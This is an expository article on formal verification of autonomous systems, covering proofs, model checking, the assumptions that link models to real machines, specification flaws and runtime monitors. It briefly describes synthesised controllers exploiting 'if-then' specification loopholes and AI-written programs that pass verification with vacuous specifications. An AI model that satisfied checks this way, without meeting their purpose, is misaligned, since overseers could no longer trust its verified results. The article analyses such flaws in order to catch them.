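# Assuring the models behind autonomous systems when their assumptions fail

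## What a proof about a model says about the real system

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or mobile robot, is a machine whose software makes decisions without a human in control. Many of these machines can injure people, so their makers need good reasons to believe they are safe. One way to get them is to write a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and then prove or compute something about how the model behaves. Whether the result also holds for the real machine depends on how well the model matches the machine and its surroundings.

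Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a broad class of control programs keeps a wheeled robot from driving into things. They also compare proof with field tests and simulation. Field tests run the real robot in real surroundings, and simulation adds many inexpensive trials, but both show correct behaviour only in the situations tried. A proof covers every run that the model allows, possibly infinitely many, but it cannot show that the model is realistic.

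A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, for example that it must keep its distance to every obstacle above zero. Verification means showing that a model or program meets its specification. Validation means checking that the model fits the world and that the specification expresses what people meant. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

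A guarantee is a property proved or computed for the model. An assumption is a condition, such as a minimum brake strength, that must hold in the world for the guarantee to apply to the real system. Some assumptions appear in the operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as road type and weather) in which the makers intend the system to operate.

### Formal models

The simplest formal model is a state machine. It lists the situations the system can be in, such as driving, braking and stopped, and the steps between them. A state machine suits software because software also runs in steps.

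A model checker is a program that takes such a model and a specification, usually written in temporal logic, a notation for words like "always" and "eventually". For a simple safety property, it starts from the initial state, follows every possible step, records each state it reaches, and tests the property there. If the property fails in some state, the path to that state is a concrete example of the fault. If the program runs out of new states without finding a failure, the property holds for the model. Luckcuck cites a case in which researchers checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against requirements from the UK's Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow. The method's weakness is that the number of states can grow until no computer can search them all.

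A car's position and speed change continuously, while its software runs in steps. Hybrid models combine the two, using differential equations to describe the continuous change. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces them with a bouncing ball. While the ball is in the air, its height x changes at the rate v and its velocity v changes at the rate −g, where g is gravity. When it touches the ground, v jumps to −c·v, where c, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its speed the ball keeps. A model like this has infinitely many states, so no program can check them all one by one.

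A theorem prover works on the claim instead. Suppose the claim is that a ball dropped from height H always stays between the ground and H. The user, or an automatic search, supplies an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every round of falling and bouncing. For a ball that loses no speed (c = 1), Platzer uses 2gx = 2gH − v², together with x ≥ 0. Rules of logic then split the claim into three smaller ones: that the invariant holds initially, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the original claim. The third is easy to prove because v² is never negative, so x cannot exceed H. To prove the second, further rules split the round into the fall and the bounce, and then reduce these to formulas about real numbers. Algorithms can decide whether such formulas are true, but they can be very slow on large problems, and a person often has to help.

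### Probabilistic models

Often we can know only how likely each outcome is, not which one will happen. A Markov chain models this as a set of states, each with probabilities for which state comes next. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds one or more actions to each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) consider such models essential in robotics, where sensors are unreliable and people move around.

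One machine can have both kinds of model. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that drives through four waypoints while sampling radiation. A state-machine model covers the logic and timing of its software, while a separate Markov chain covers what depends on chance, including the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone and the rate of radiation events.

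Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe how a probabilistic model checker gets its answer. It first expands a short description of the model into an explicit table of states and probabilities; their teaching example, a children's board game, comes to about 22,500 states. Then it solves a system of equations. Let p(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from state s. In a bad state p(s) = 1, and everywhere else

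p(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and the sum runs over all s′. In words, the risk from here is the risk under the worst available action, averaged over the places where that action may lead. The smallest numbers that satisfy all the equations together are the answer. At the end the tool can also return the policy that produces the worst case, which helps engineers see what went wrong.

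A probability computed this way is conditional on the model's assumptions, just as a proof is. If the table puts the chance of a sensor failure at one in a thousand and the true chance is one in fifty, the arithmetic is still right, but the answer is of little use for the real robot.

### A car that stops in 35 metres

Take a car driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its software needs a time τ to react, during which the car keeps its speed, and after that it brakes with a constant deceleration b. The distance it needs is

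v·τ + v²/(2b).

The first term is the distance travelled while reacting, and the second is the distance travelled while braking. Mitsch and colleagues proved a more general condition for a robot that may also accelerate at a rate A during the reaction time. The robot must keep a distance greater than v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aτ²/2 + τv), which reduces to the short formula when A is zero.

For example, a model might assume that a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has a reaction time of 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². The car then travels 10 m before the brakes act and 25 m after, 35 m in all. A proof can establish that the car in the model never hits a stationary obstacle that was more than 35 m away when the sensors detected it. If rain reduces the real car's braking to 4 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 50 m and its total stopping distance rises to 60 m. When the sensors detect an obstacle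 36 m ahead, the car in the model stops 1 m short of it, but the real car hits it at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

The error was in the value chosen for b, the braking deceleration. The algebra is correct, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 35 m, but no car on this road brakes that hard. The general theorem also holds for every positive value of b. Mitsch and colleagues point out that engineers can set b to the brakes' minimum specification or to the braking that the current terrain allows.

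The example also assumes that the obstacle stays where it is. Even on a dry road, where the car needs 3 s to stop, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time, which raises the safe distance to 39.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for moving obstacles, but it assumes an upper limit on the obstacles' speed.

One response is to build a more pessimistic, or conservative, model. It allows at least every dangerous behaviour that can occur in reality, so whatever is safe in the model is also safe in reality. A model in which the car may brake at any rate from 4 m/s² upwards is conservative for both the dry and the wet road, and gives a safe distance of 60 m. On a dry road, this is 25 m more than the car needs. The model is conservative only where the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, so, like the old model, it fails on ice, where braking is weaker.

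*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that engineers usually fit a model to make its average error small, which does not limit how far the real system may stray from it. A safety result proved for the model carries over to the real system only if the model accounts for all these deviations. One exact way to require this is that, at every time step, the model can reach every output the real system can reach.

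Nobody has the complete set of outputs a physical machine can reach, so *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) uses measurements instead. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) likewise check containment on a finite set of test cases and give a statistical guarantee for the rest in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Calling a model conservative is therefore an empirical claim, and the amount of data supporting it varies.

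### The bridge between model and world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers, put the relation between proof and reality into one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters are:

- m is the model, here the braking equation.
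- x is the material that engineers used at design time, such as training data or calibration logs. For the car it would include the brake tests that produced the figure of 8 m/s².
- Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, a property of the model and its design data alone: the modelled car stops within 35 m.
- w is the real system, one particular car with its own tyres.
- e is the set of conditions it meets in operation, such as the road surface, the light and other people.
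- u is the whole combination (w, e, m, x), the real car on its road paired with the model and data that are supposed to describe it.
- A is the assumption: this car on this road reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² or better, and the obstacle stands still.
- G is the operational guarantee, that the real car does not hit the obstacle.

In words, if the model m and its design data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. Verification establishes the first condition but contributes nothing to the second, because A is about the pairing and work on m alone cannot settle it. The same reasoning applies to probabilistic results, since "the probability of a collision is below one in a million" is also either true or false of a model.

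When A is false, the proof does not establish whether G holds. The car may still be safe because the obstacle happened to be 80 m away.

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be capable of turning out either true or false. They left out statements like "the environment behaves reasonably", which exclude nothing. A usable example is the assumption of no distribution shift, which involves all four of w, e, m and x. It means that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model. Statistical tests can show that this assumption is false.

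### Three ways to go wrong

A system with a correct proof can still do harm, and the formula helps to locate the fault.

The specification may be wrong. Mitsch and colleagues discuss passive safety, which requires the robot to be standing still whenever a collision happens. A robot can satisfy this requirement by stopping where an oncoming vehicle has no room left to stop, which they call going "kamikaze". Then Ĝ, A and G are all true and somebody still gets hurt, because G was not what people wanted. A better proof of G would not have revealed the problem. Under their stronger requirement, passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave others enough distance to react and brake.

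Or A may have been false from the start because the model was wrong. Platzer's proof about a bouncing ball assumes c = 1, which means the ball keeps all its speed when it bounces. No real ball does, and comparing the model with real bounces reveals the error at once. Platzer adds that renaming the proof file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" would leave the proof valid but make no car safer. The same kind of error is less obvious in serious work. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) found studies that assumed the robot's surroundings were static and known in advance, which is often unrealistic. Adding probabilities helps only in part, because a model checker can explore only the behaviours included in the model.

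Third, A may have been true when the engineers finished but become false later, for example because tyres wear, a stored map goes out of date, or a supplier changes a component. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues note that in industrial development even a minor change of this sort usually invalidates the affected models, so engineers have to fit and validate them again.

How to classify the wet-road case depends on the car's operational design domain. If the domain includes rain, 8 m/s² was wrong from the beginning and better validation should have caught it. If it covers only dry roads, the model was sound, but the car has left its domain and an onboard system has to detect that. Neither better validation nor onboard detection fixes a bad specification.

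Researchers disagree about how far anyone can ensure that the assumptions A hold, and about what should happen when they fail. The answers depend largely on whether engineers can write down all the assumptions, and whether a running system can detect a false one early enough to do something safe. Some researchers think careful work before deployment can make specifications and models sound, with conservative models as a main tool. Others, including Platzer, argue that a proof counts only while a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system, confirms its assumptions. If they fail, the monitor hands over to a simple, trusted fallback. A third approach includes the uncertainty in the model itself, for instance by giving probabilities as ranges instead of single numbers. Others think developers should focus mainly on the world model, the representation of the surroundings on which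 the system or its safety proof relies. Sceptics of these modelling approaches argue that confidence has to come from testing the real system.

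## The view that specifications and models can be made sound before deployment

Many engineers want to find wrong specifications and models before a system goes into service, partly because fixing them then costs less. During design, correcting a misread requirement means editing a document and running the proof again. After deployment, it can mean new software for every vehicle, and the error may have been discovered through an accident. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give avoiding such rework as one reason to put requirements into logic early. Designers can also still change the sensors, the controller or the operational design domain, while a car already on the road is limited to the responses its makers prepared.

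The other argument is that a conservative model can be useful without being exact. Engineers need only a lower limit on braking that they can defend, not the exact braking on each road. Similarly, if nobody can describe a component in equations, engineers can model it as able to do anything and prove what the rest of the system can tolerate.

### Checking the specification

A proof that a system meets a specification is worth little if the specification is flawed. Several kinds of flaw can be found without comparing the specification to the real world.

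Requirements are consistent if at least one possible behaviour satisfies all of them. Suppose one team requires a delivery robot to move at 0.5 m/s or faster whenever it is switched on, and another requires it to stand still for five seconds after start-up. No behaviour satisfies both. A program can detect such a conflict by searching for a run that meets every requirement and reporting that none exists.

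Realisability is a stronger condition. It asks whether some controller can meet the specification whatever the surroundings do. Take a robot whose route leads through a doorway, with three requirements:

- Stop whenever a person is within 2 m.
- Never stand still in a doorway.
- Drive on whenever nobody is within 2 m.

These requirements are consistent, because a run in which nobody ever comes near the robot satisfies them all. But no controller can guarantee them, because the robot has to drive into the doorway when nobody is around, and if a person then steps up to it, it must both stop and not stop.

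To find such problems, an algorithm treats the specification as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It first marks every situation in which a requirement has already failed. It then marks every situation in which, whatever the controller does, some event can lead to a marked situation, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to mark. If the starting situation is marked, no controller can meet the specification, and engineers can see why from the sequence of events that defeats every controller. Newcomb and Ochoa describe FRET, a tool that translates requirements from a restricted form of English into logic and passes them to other programs that check realisability.

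The usual repair is to add an assumption, for example that nobody is within 2 m of the robot while it is in a doorway. The specification then has the form "if the assumption holds, then the requirements hold". This is realisable, but it creates a loophole in synthesis, where a program constructs the controller from the specification. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. Here it could drive the robot into a doorway where somebody is already standing. The assumption then fails, which makes the statement true of the whole run, even though the robot should have stopped seconds earlier. A human programmer would be unlikely to write such a controller, but a synthesis program can return any controller that makes the formula true.

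Engineers can close the loophole by wording the assumption so that only the surroundings can break it, for example "nobody *walks up* to a robot that is in a doorway". Or they can require the robot to meet its requirements up to the moment the assumption fails. It would then have to stop in the corridor, 2 m short of the person. It is also worth checking that the finished controller still allows runs in which the assumption holds.

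A finished proof can contain the same logical trap, called vacuity. "Whenever the sensors detect an obstacle, the robot stops" is true of a model in which the sensors never detect one. This can happen through a simple mistake, such as never updating an "obstacle detected" variable that starts as false. The model checker reports success just as it would for any other proof. One test is to use the model checker to look for a run that contains a detection. Another is to replace "the robot stops" with something impossible. If the model checker still proves the altered requirement, the model never detects an obstacle, and the original proof established nothing about stopping.

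All of these checks compare the specification with itself or with the model, so none can detect a requirement that is consistent, realisable and non-vacuous but not what people wanted. One example is the passive safety rule that let a robot stop in front of an oncoming vehicle. To find such errors, somebody has to read the requirement and think about it.

### Working out what the model has to assume

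Many autonomous systems use a neural network to interpret camera images, and there is no good mathematical model of how such a network behaves on every possible image. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the camera and network with a component that can output any value at any time. They then computed which sequences of outputs the rest of the system can receive without failing.

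The case study is an experimental system for taxiing aircraft. A network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties, that the aircraft stay within 8 m of the centre line and that its heading never differ from the line by more than 35 degrees. In the coarsest version of the model, the position has three values (left, centre, right), and so does the heading.

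The researchers first checked the system with perfect perception and found no errors, so any remaining danger had to come from the network. Then they ran an algorithm with five steps:

1. It combines the model of controller and aircraft with the safety property, so that every run that breaks the property ends in an error state. It hides all steps except the aircraft's true position and the network's estimates.
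2. It works backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state without any further estimate from the network, that state counts as an error too, because no network could prevent what follows.
3. It groups together the states that the same sequence of observations could lead to. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. It adds a harmless extra state for sequences that the controller and aircraft never produce, so that the result places no restriction on them.
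5. It deletes the error state and every step into it.

This leaves a small state machine, called the weakest assumption because it forbids nothing unnecessarily. The system is safe with a given network if and only if the network's outputs stay within the assumption.

The assumption allows many mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading further right. If the network reports this correctly, the controller steers left, as it should. The controller also steers left if the network wrongly places the aircraft in the centre but heading right, or in the right-hand band but heading straight. These three estimates are safe, and the other six lead to an error. The calculation therefore gives the network's developers a more useful requirement than "be accurate", because it shows which mistakes they need to prevent.

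The method also scaled well on this problem. With three position bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and the version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates had 7. With 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

This does not show that TaxiNet is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network and camera satisfy the assumption, and propose using it as a test requirement and monitoring it during operation. To estimate how often a monitor would raise an alarm, they ran the network on 11,108 images and put the resulting error rates into a probabilistic model. One network placed the aircraft in the centre 68.1% of the time when it was actually in the left-hand band. In the model, the monitored system never violated either safety property,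 but the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the runs grew longer. That probability rose much more slowly for a more accurate network.

If each step had a 1% chance of breaking the assumption, the chance of at least one break would be 63% after 100 steps and more than 99.99% after 1,000. Every alarm in this model aborts the run, so the aircraft is safe partly because it often stops. The guarantee also assumes that the aircraft moves sideways by at most one band per step, and someone still has to show that the real aircraft does.

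### Mining assumptions from simulations

The algorithm needs a model simple enough to search completely. For a detailed simulator that models tyres, weather and other traffic, engineers can instead mine an assumption. They run many simulations under varied conditions, label each as safe or unsafe, and use a learning program to find a simple condition that separates the two groups.

The car from the previous section travels at 20 m/s and has a reaction time of 0.5 s. If its sensors detect a stationary obstacle at 50 m, it covers 10 m while reacting and must then brake at more than 5 m/s² to stop within the remaining 40 m. An engineer who didn't know the formula could simulate 10,000 stops with braking rates between 3 and 9 m/s², see that every collision happened below about 5 m/s², and propose "the car brakes at more than 5 m/s²" as the assumption. A second program could then search for a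 collision that happens even when the assumption holds. If it finds one, the engineer tightens the assumption and searches again.

Mining can reveal a condition that nobody had written down, but only if the condition concerns quantities that the simulation varied. If every simulated road was level, the mined assumption cannot account for slope. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces a car's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A car that brakes at 5.2 m/s² on level road satisfies the mined assumption, but on this slope it slows at only 4.7 m/s², needs about 52.5 m to stop, and hits the obstacle.

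### Fitting the model to recorded runs

Simulations and weakest assumptions show what must be true for the system to be safe. Conformance testing checks whether the model fits the machine. Engineers record runs of the machine, give the model the same inputs, and see whether every recorded output lies within the range the model allows. If an output falls outside that range, they widen the model's disturbance bounds just enough to include it. These bounds limit how far reality may depart from the model's basic equation. Lützow and colleagues' reachset conformance is a form of this test.

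For the car, the basic equation might be that each tenth of a second of braking reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s, plus or minus a disturbance of at most w. Suppose the reductions in a set of dry-road tests lie between 0.73 and 0.85 m/s. Then w has to be at least 0.07 m/s, the weakest braking in the model is 7.3 m/s², and the safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 35 m to about 37 m. Adding one wet-road test with a reduction of only 0.42 m/s would raise w to 0.38 m/s and the safe distance to nearly 58 m.

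This may be far more than the car needs even in the wet. The reduction of 0.42 might have happened only once, for a tenth of a second, as the car crossed a puddle. But the model allows the same disturbance at every step, so its worst case is a car crossing puddles all the way to the obstacle. Engineers can reduce the excess by improving the equation, for instance by adding a term for water on the road, which leaves less for the disturbance to cover. But then they have to justify the new term with further tests.

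Passing the test on the runs used to set the bounds is weak evidence, because engineers chose the bounds to fit those runs. New runs are better evidence. If 300 independent new runs all stay within the bounds, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a hundred will leave them, provided future runs take place under the same mix of conditions as the tests.

### Two tools on one inspection robot

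*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, the study of the radiation-sampling robot, illustrates what careful design-time work covers. The robot patrols a nuclear store under a supervising program called the safety wrapper. The wrapper allows full speed at normal radiation levels, slows the robot above one threshold, and halts it above a higher one until somebody retrieves it. In both restricted modes, the wrapper ignores the operator's commands.

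The researchers drew the control software as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and checked them with the model checker FDR4. In the wrapper's 209 states, FDR4 found no deadlock (a state in which nothing further can happen) and no case where the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Other requirements are that the robot visits its waypoints in order, that a low battery ends the mission, and that the right speed command follows each radiation reading. A wrapper that froze after a reading would satisfy the speed requirement, which forbids only wrong commands, so the separate check for deadlocks is essential.

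The researchers wrote their Markov chain for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which can also compute the probability that the mission succeeds and the expected number of moves. The scenario is illustrative, and the probabilities are constants in the model file: 1% per move for entering a forbidden zone, 8% per reading for warning-level radiation and 2% per reading for critical radiation. A robot that attempts all four moves of its patrol has about a 4% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If the true figure per move were 5%, that chance would be about 19%, and determining which figure is right requires data from a robot in a real store.

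One of the printed PRISM properties also shows how easily a specification can miss its purpose. According to its description, warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, which reduces the robot's speed. The formula is P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], which requires that, with probability 1, there is some point (F) at which the reading is at warning level (rad = 1) and the robot is in Caution mode (sw = 1). A robot that ignored ten warnings and obeyed the eleventh would satisfy this formula. With the published constants, most missions end without any warning, so even a perfectly built robot would fail it. To match the description, the formula should have the form "at every moment, if there is a warning, Caution mode follows".

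### Proofs and specifications written by AI

The traditional objection to design-time proof, that it takes too much expert labour, has lost most of its force. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

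An unreliable author is less of a problem for proofs than for most other texts. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small verified program, rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

But the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems about the 123 libraries show that the programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, when started from one of 239 test entry points, on inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled processor and operating system. This guarantee is valuable against attackers, but it does not cover whether a library computes the right answer. In the formula that links model and world, making proofs easier to produce helps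 establish the abstract guarantee Ĝ faster, but it does not help establish the assumption A or determine whether G is what people want.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a formal-methods company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that verification needs a property to verify, and that TLA+, a widely used specification language, cannot express some properties. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* provides some direct evidence that the weak point has moved. The company describes how a mistake in the trusted base, the part that people have to get right by hand, weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, although the weaker one would have been easier and the proof checker did not require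 the stronger one.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written programs pass verification without specifying what a correct result is. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what the result of a piece of code must satisfy. When they reproduced an earlier published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no ensures clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The verifier had checked that the programs were well formed and would terminate, but most of them contained no general statement of the right answer for it to check.

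The 1.9% figure overstates the problem in one respect, since a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and the examples in that method's prompt contained no such clauses. A second experiment avoids this objection. The researchers' own system required every verified program to be tied to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of these programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

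Language models can also write the specifications. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, had each model translate every requirement into temporal logic five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Each model got between 63% and 83% of its formulas right. The hardest requirement, with 17% correct across all models, was a short rule that permits manual override except under two named conditions. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". That formula is true whenever one of the conditions holds, whatever happens to the override, so it never forbids an override. The mistake is closely related to vacuity, and Newcomb and Ochoa warn that such formulas look plausible at first glance.

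Those six models all date from 2025, and later ones probably do better. Results also depend on the method. In the system described in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a language model first breaks each requirement into a tree of simpler parts. On industrial requirements, every resulting formula was well formed and 88.4% had the right meaning. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, a specification of 20 such requirements would be entirely correct only about one time in twelve.

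There is also no mechanical test for whether a translation is right. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that two correct formulas may use different names for the same event and share no model on which a program could compare them, so it used another language model to judge the meaning. Assumptions can go wrong in the same way as requirements. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verifiable code, includes a case in which a model wrote "less than" where "at most" was correct, and so excluded valid inputs. A proof under that assumption would be correct but would not apply to those inputs.

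*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) concludes that engineers cannot take AI-written properties at face value. This seems right, but engineers can still use them, because the checks for consistency, realisability and vacuity are automatic and can be run on a thousand formulas as easily as on ten. People can then spend their time deciding whether the requirements are the ones they want, which no program can decide for them.

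### The price of a cautious model

The strongest claim for design-time assurance was that a conservative model needn't be exact. But every widening of the model has a cost. Suppose again that the car's sensors detect obstacles at 50 m and that its software reacts in 0.5 s. The weaker the braking the model allows, the slower the car has to drive for the proof to go through:

| Weakest braking in the model | Stopping distance at 20 m/s (72 km/h) | Highest speed with a proof |
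|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 35 m | 88 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 60 m | 65 km/h |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 210 m | 34 km/h |

A single model that covers all three surfaces is sound on each of them, but it limits the car to 34 km/h even on a dry road in summer. The proof fails at 72 km/h, although the car would be safe at that speed on most days. If the model also allows a pedestrian to step out at any point and at any speed, there may be no speed above zero for which a proof exists. Similarly, if the taxiing aircraft's model allows the network to be arbitrarily wrong, the resulting system is safe but eventually stops.

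Engineers therefore have to leave some possible behaviours out, and they rely on tests to decide which ones they can safely omit. Bounds that cover every recorded run on dry and wet roads may not cover runs on ice. A winter test would show whether they do, but someone has to think of ice before running one. For conditions that nobody thought to test, engineers have to guess how wide the bounds should be, and the proof doesn't show whether they guessed well.

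This objection matters less for some systems than for others. An inspection robot in a closed store meets a limited range of floors, obstacles and people, and its makers can accept it driving slowly or stopping. A conservative model with a carefully checked specification may provide most of the assurance such a robot needs. A car that has to keep up with traffic in all weathers needs tighter bounds, so its makers need a way to detect, while it drives, when road conditions no longer satisfy those bounds.

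## The view that a proof holds only while its assumptions are monitored

A car doesn't need one model that covers every surface if an onboard program keeps checking the road's grip. It can use the tight dry-road model, drive at up to 88 km/h, and slow down when the check fails. Monitoring can recover some of the speed lost to a conservative model. The strongest advocates of monitoring see this as a side benefit, because they think a proof does not apply to the real machine at all without such checks.

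Mitsch and Platzer (2016) argue in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the world. Parts break, sensors are imprecise, and engineers simplify the physics or assume too much about other road users in order to complete a proof. Mitsch and Platzer accept such simplification because a proof about a simple model is more useful than a failed attempt on a complicated one. But without an exact description of the real system, engineers cannot prove before deployment that it will do only what the model allows. They can, however, check whether its behavior matches the model while it runs, and the proof applies only as long as it does.

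In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) divide the work between proof and monitoring, which they write as (A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm). Engineers prove before deployment that the guarantee G follows from the assumption A. After deployment, a monitor checks A and raises an alarm if A fails.

The conditions to monitor need to be chosen carefully. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* starts from the usual form of a proved claim: if a starting condition holds, then a safety condition holds however many times the controller acts and the physical system responds. Monitoring the safety condition itself is too late, because in the case of a car, the collision has already happened by the time the condition fails. The starting condition is easy to check if sensors can measure it, and if it is false, the system should not start.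 For the controller, a monitor can test each command and override the bad ones. Physics has no source code to inspect, so a monitor can only compare what happened with what the model predicted and trigger the best available fallback if they differ.

### A trusted controller in reserve

An alarm helps only if the system can then do something safe. The Simplex architecture, an older design for control software, uses three components to make this possible. An untrusted controller, which may be experimental software or a neural network that nobody can fully verify, runs the system in normal operation. A trusted fallback controller is simple enough to verify, for instance because it only brakes. A monitor between the controllers and the actuators (the brakes, motors or valves) passes on the untrusted controller's commands while a stated condition holds, and switches to the fallback when the condition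 fails.

Developers can then retrain or replace the complicated controller without repeating the safety proof, which depends only on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. But the monitor must check whether the fallback can still prevent a collision, and trigger the switch before it no longer can. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop even with no reaction time, so switching to the brakes 20 m before a wall is too late.

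Mitsch and Platzer point out that Simplex concentrates on controller faults, such as late or forbidden commands, and that several related methods assume the physical system matches its model perfectly. On an icy road, such a monitor would approve every command from a controller that was correct for dry asphalt. Their own method, ModelPlex, keeps the Simplex arrangement but also checks the physical system against its model, and it derives the monitored conditions by proof.

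### The water tank

Their running example is a tank whose controller measures the water level x and sets a flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining. They write its hybrid model as a short program, called a hybrid program. One round of the program has four steps:

- f := ∗ picks any number as the flow. The model leaves open how the real controller makes its choice, so it covers every controller whose choices pass the next test.
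- ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε) keeps only the runs in which the condition in brackets holds. The tank can drain at 1 litre per second at most. The inflow must be low enough that the remaining space, the capacity m minus the level x, does not overfill within ε seconds, the longest time before the controller runs again.
- t := 0 resets a stopwatch.
- {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & H} lets time pass. The level changes at the rate f while the stopwatch runs. H stands for two limits: the level never goes below zero, and at most ε seconds pass.

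A ∗ after the whole round repeats it any number of times.

The safety claim is

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank] (0 ≤ x ≤ m),

where "tank" stands for the program and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". In words, a tank that starts between empty and full stays between empty and full.

The proof uses 0 ≤ x ≤ m as its invariant. In one round the level can rise by at most f·ε, and the test keeps f·ε at or below m − x, so the level stays at or below m. If a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and the controller runs every second, the inflow may be at most (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second, which would exactly fill the tank in one second.

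### Deriving the monitor by proof

Monitoring the invariant can detect a problem too late, because an invariant can still hold after the system has stopped following the model. For the tank, the invariant is the same as the safety condition, so it fails only once the tank has overflowed.

ModelPlex therefore compares two consecutive readings and tests whether the model has a run that leads from the earlier one to the later one. As a formula, this is

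⟨tank⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺),

where the angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run" and the plus signs mark the new readings. The formula is exactly the right test, but an onboard computer cannot evaluate it quickly, because it contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation. So engineers give it to a theorem prover before deployment. The prover cannot prove it, since it is false for some readings, but the attempt simplifies it:

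1. The prover replaces the loop with a single round, because the monitor will run once per round.
2. It turns "pick any f" into "there is an f", and the test into a condition on that f.
3. It solves the differential equation. After T seconds the level is x + f·T, and the limits on level and time must have held throughout.
4. It substitutes the recorded flow f⁺ for f and the recorded time t⁺ for T, so nothing remains to search for.

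Only arithmetic is left:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

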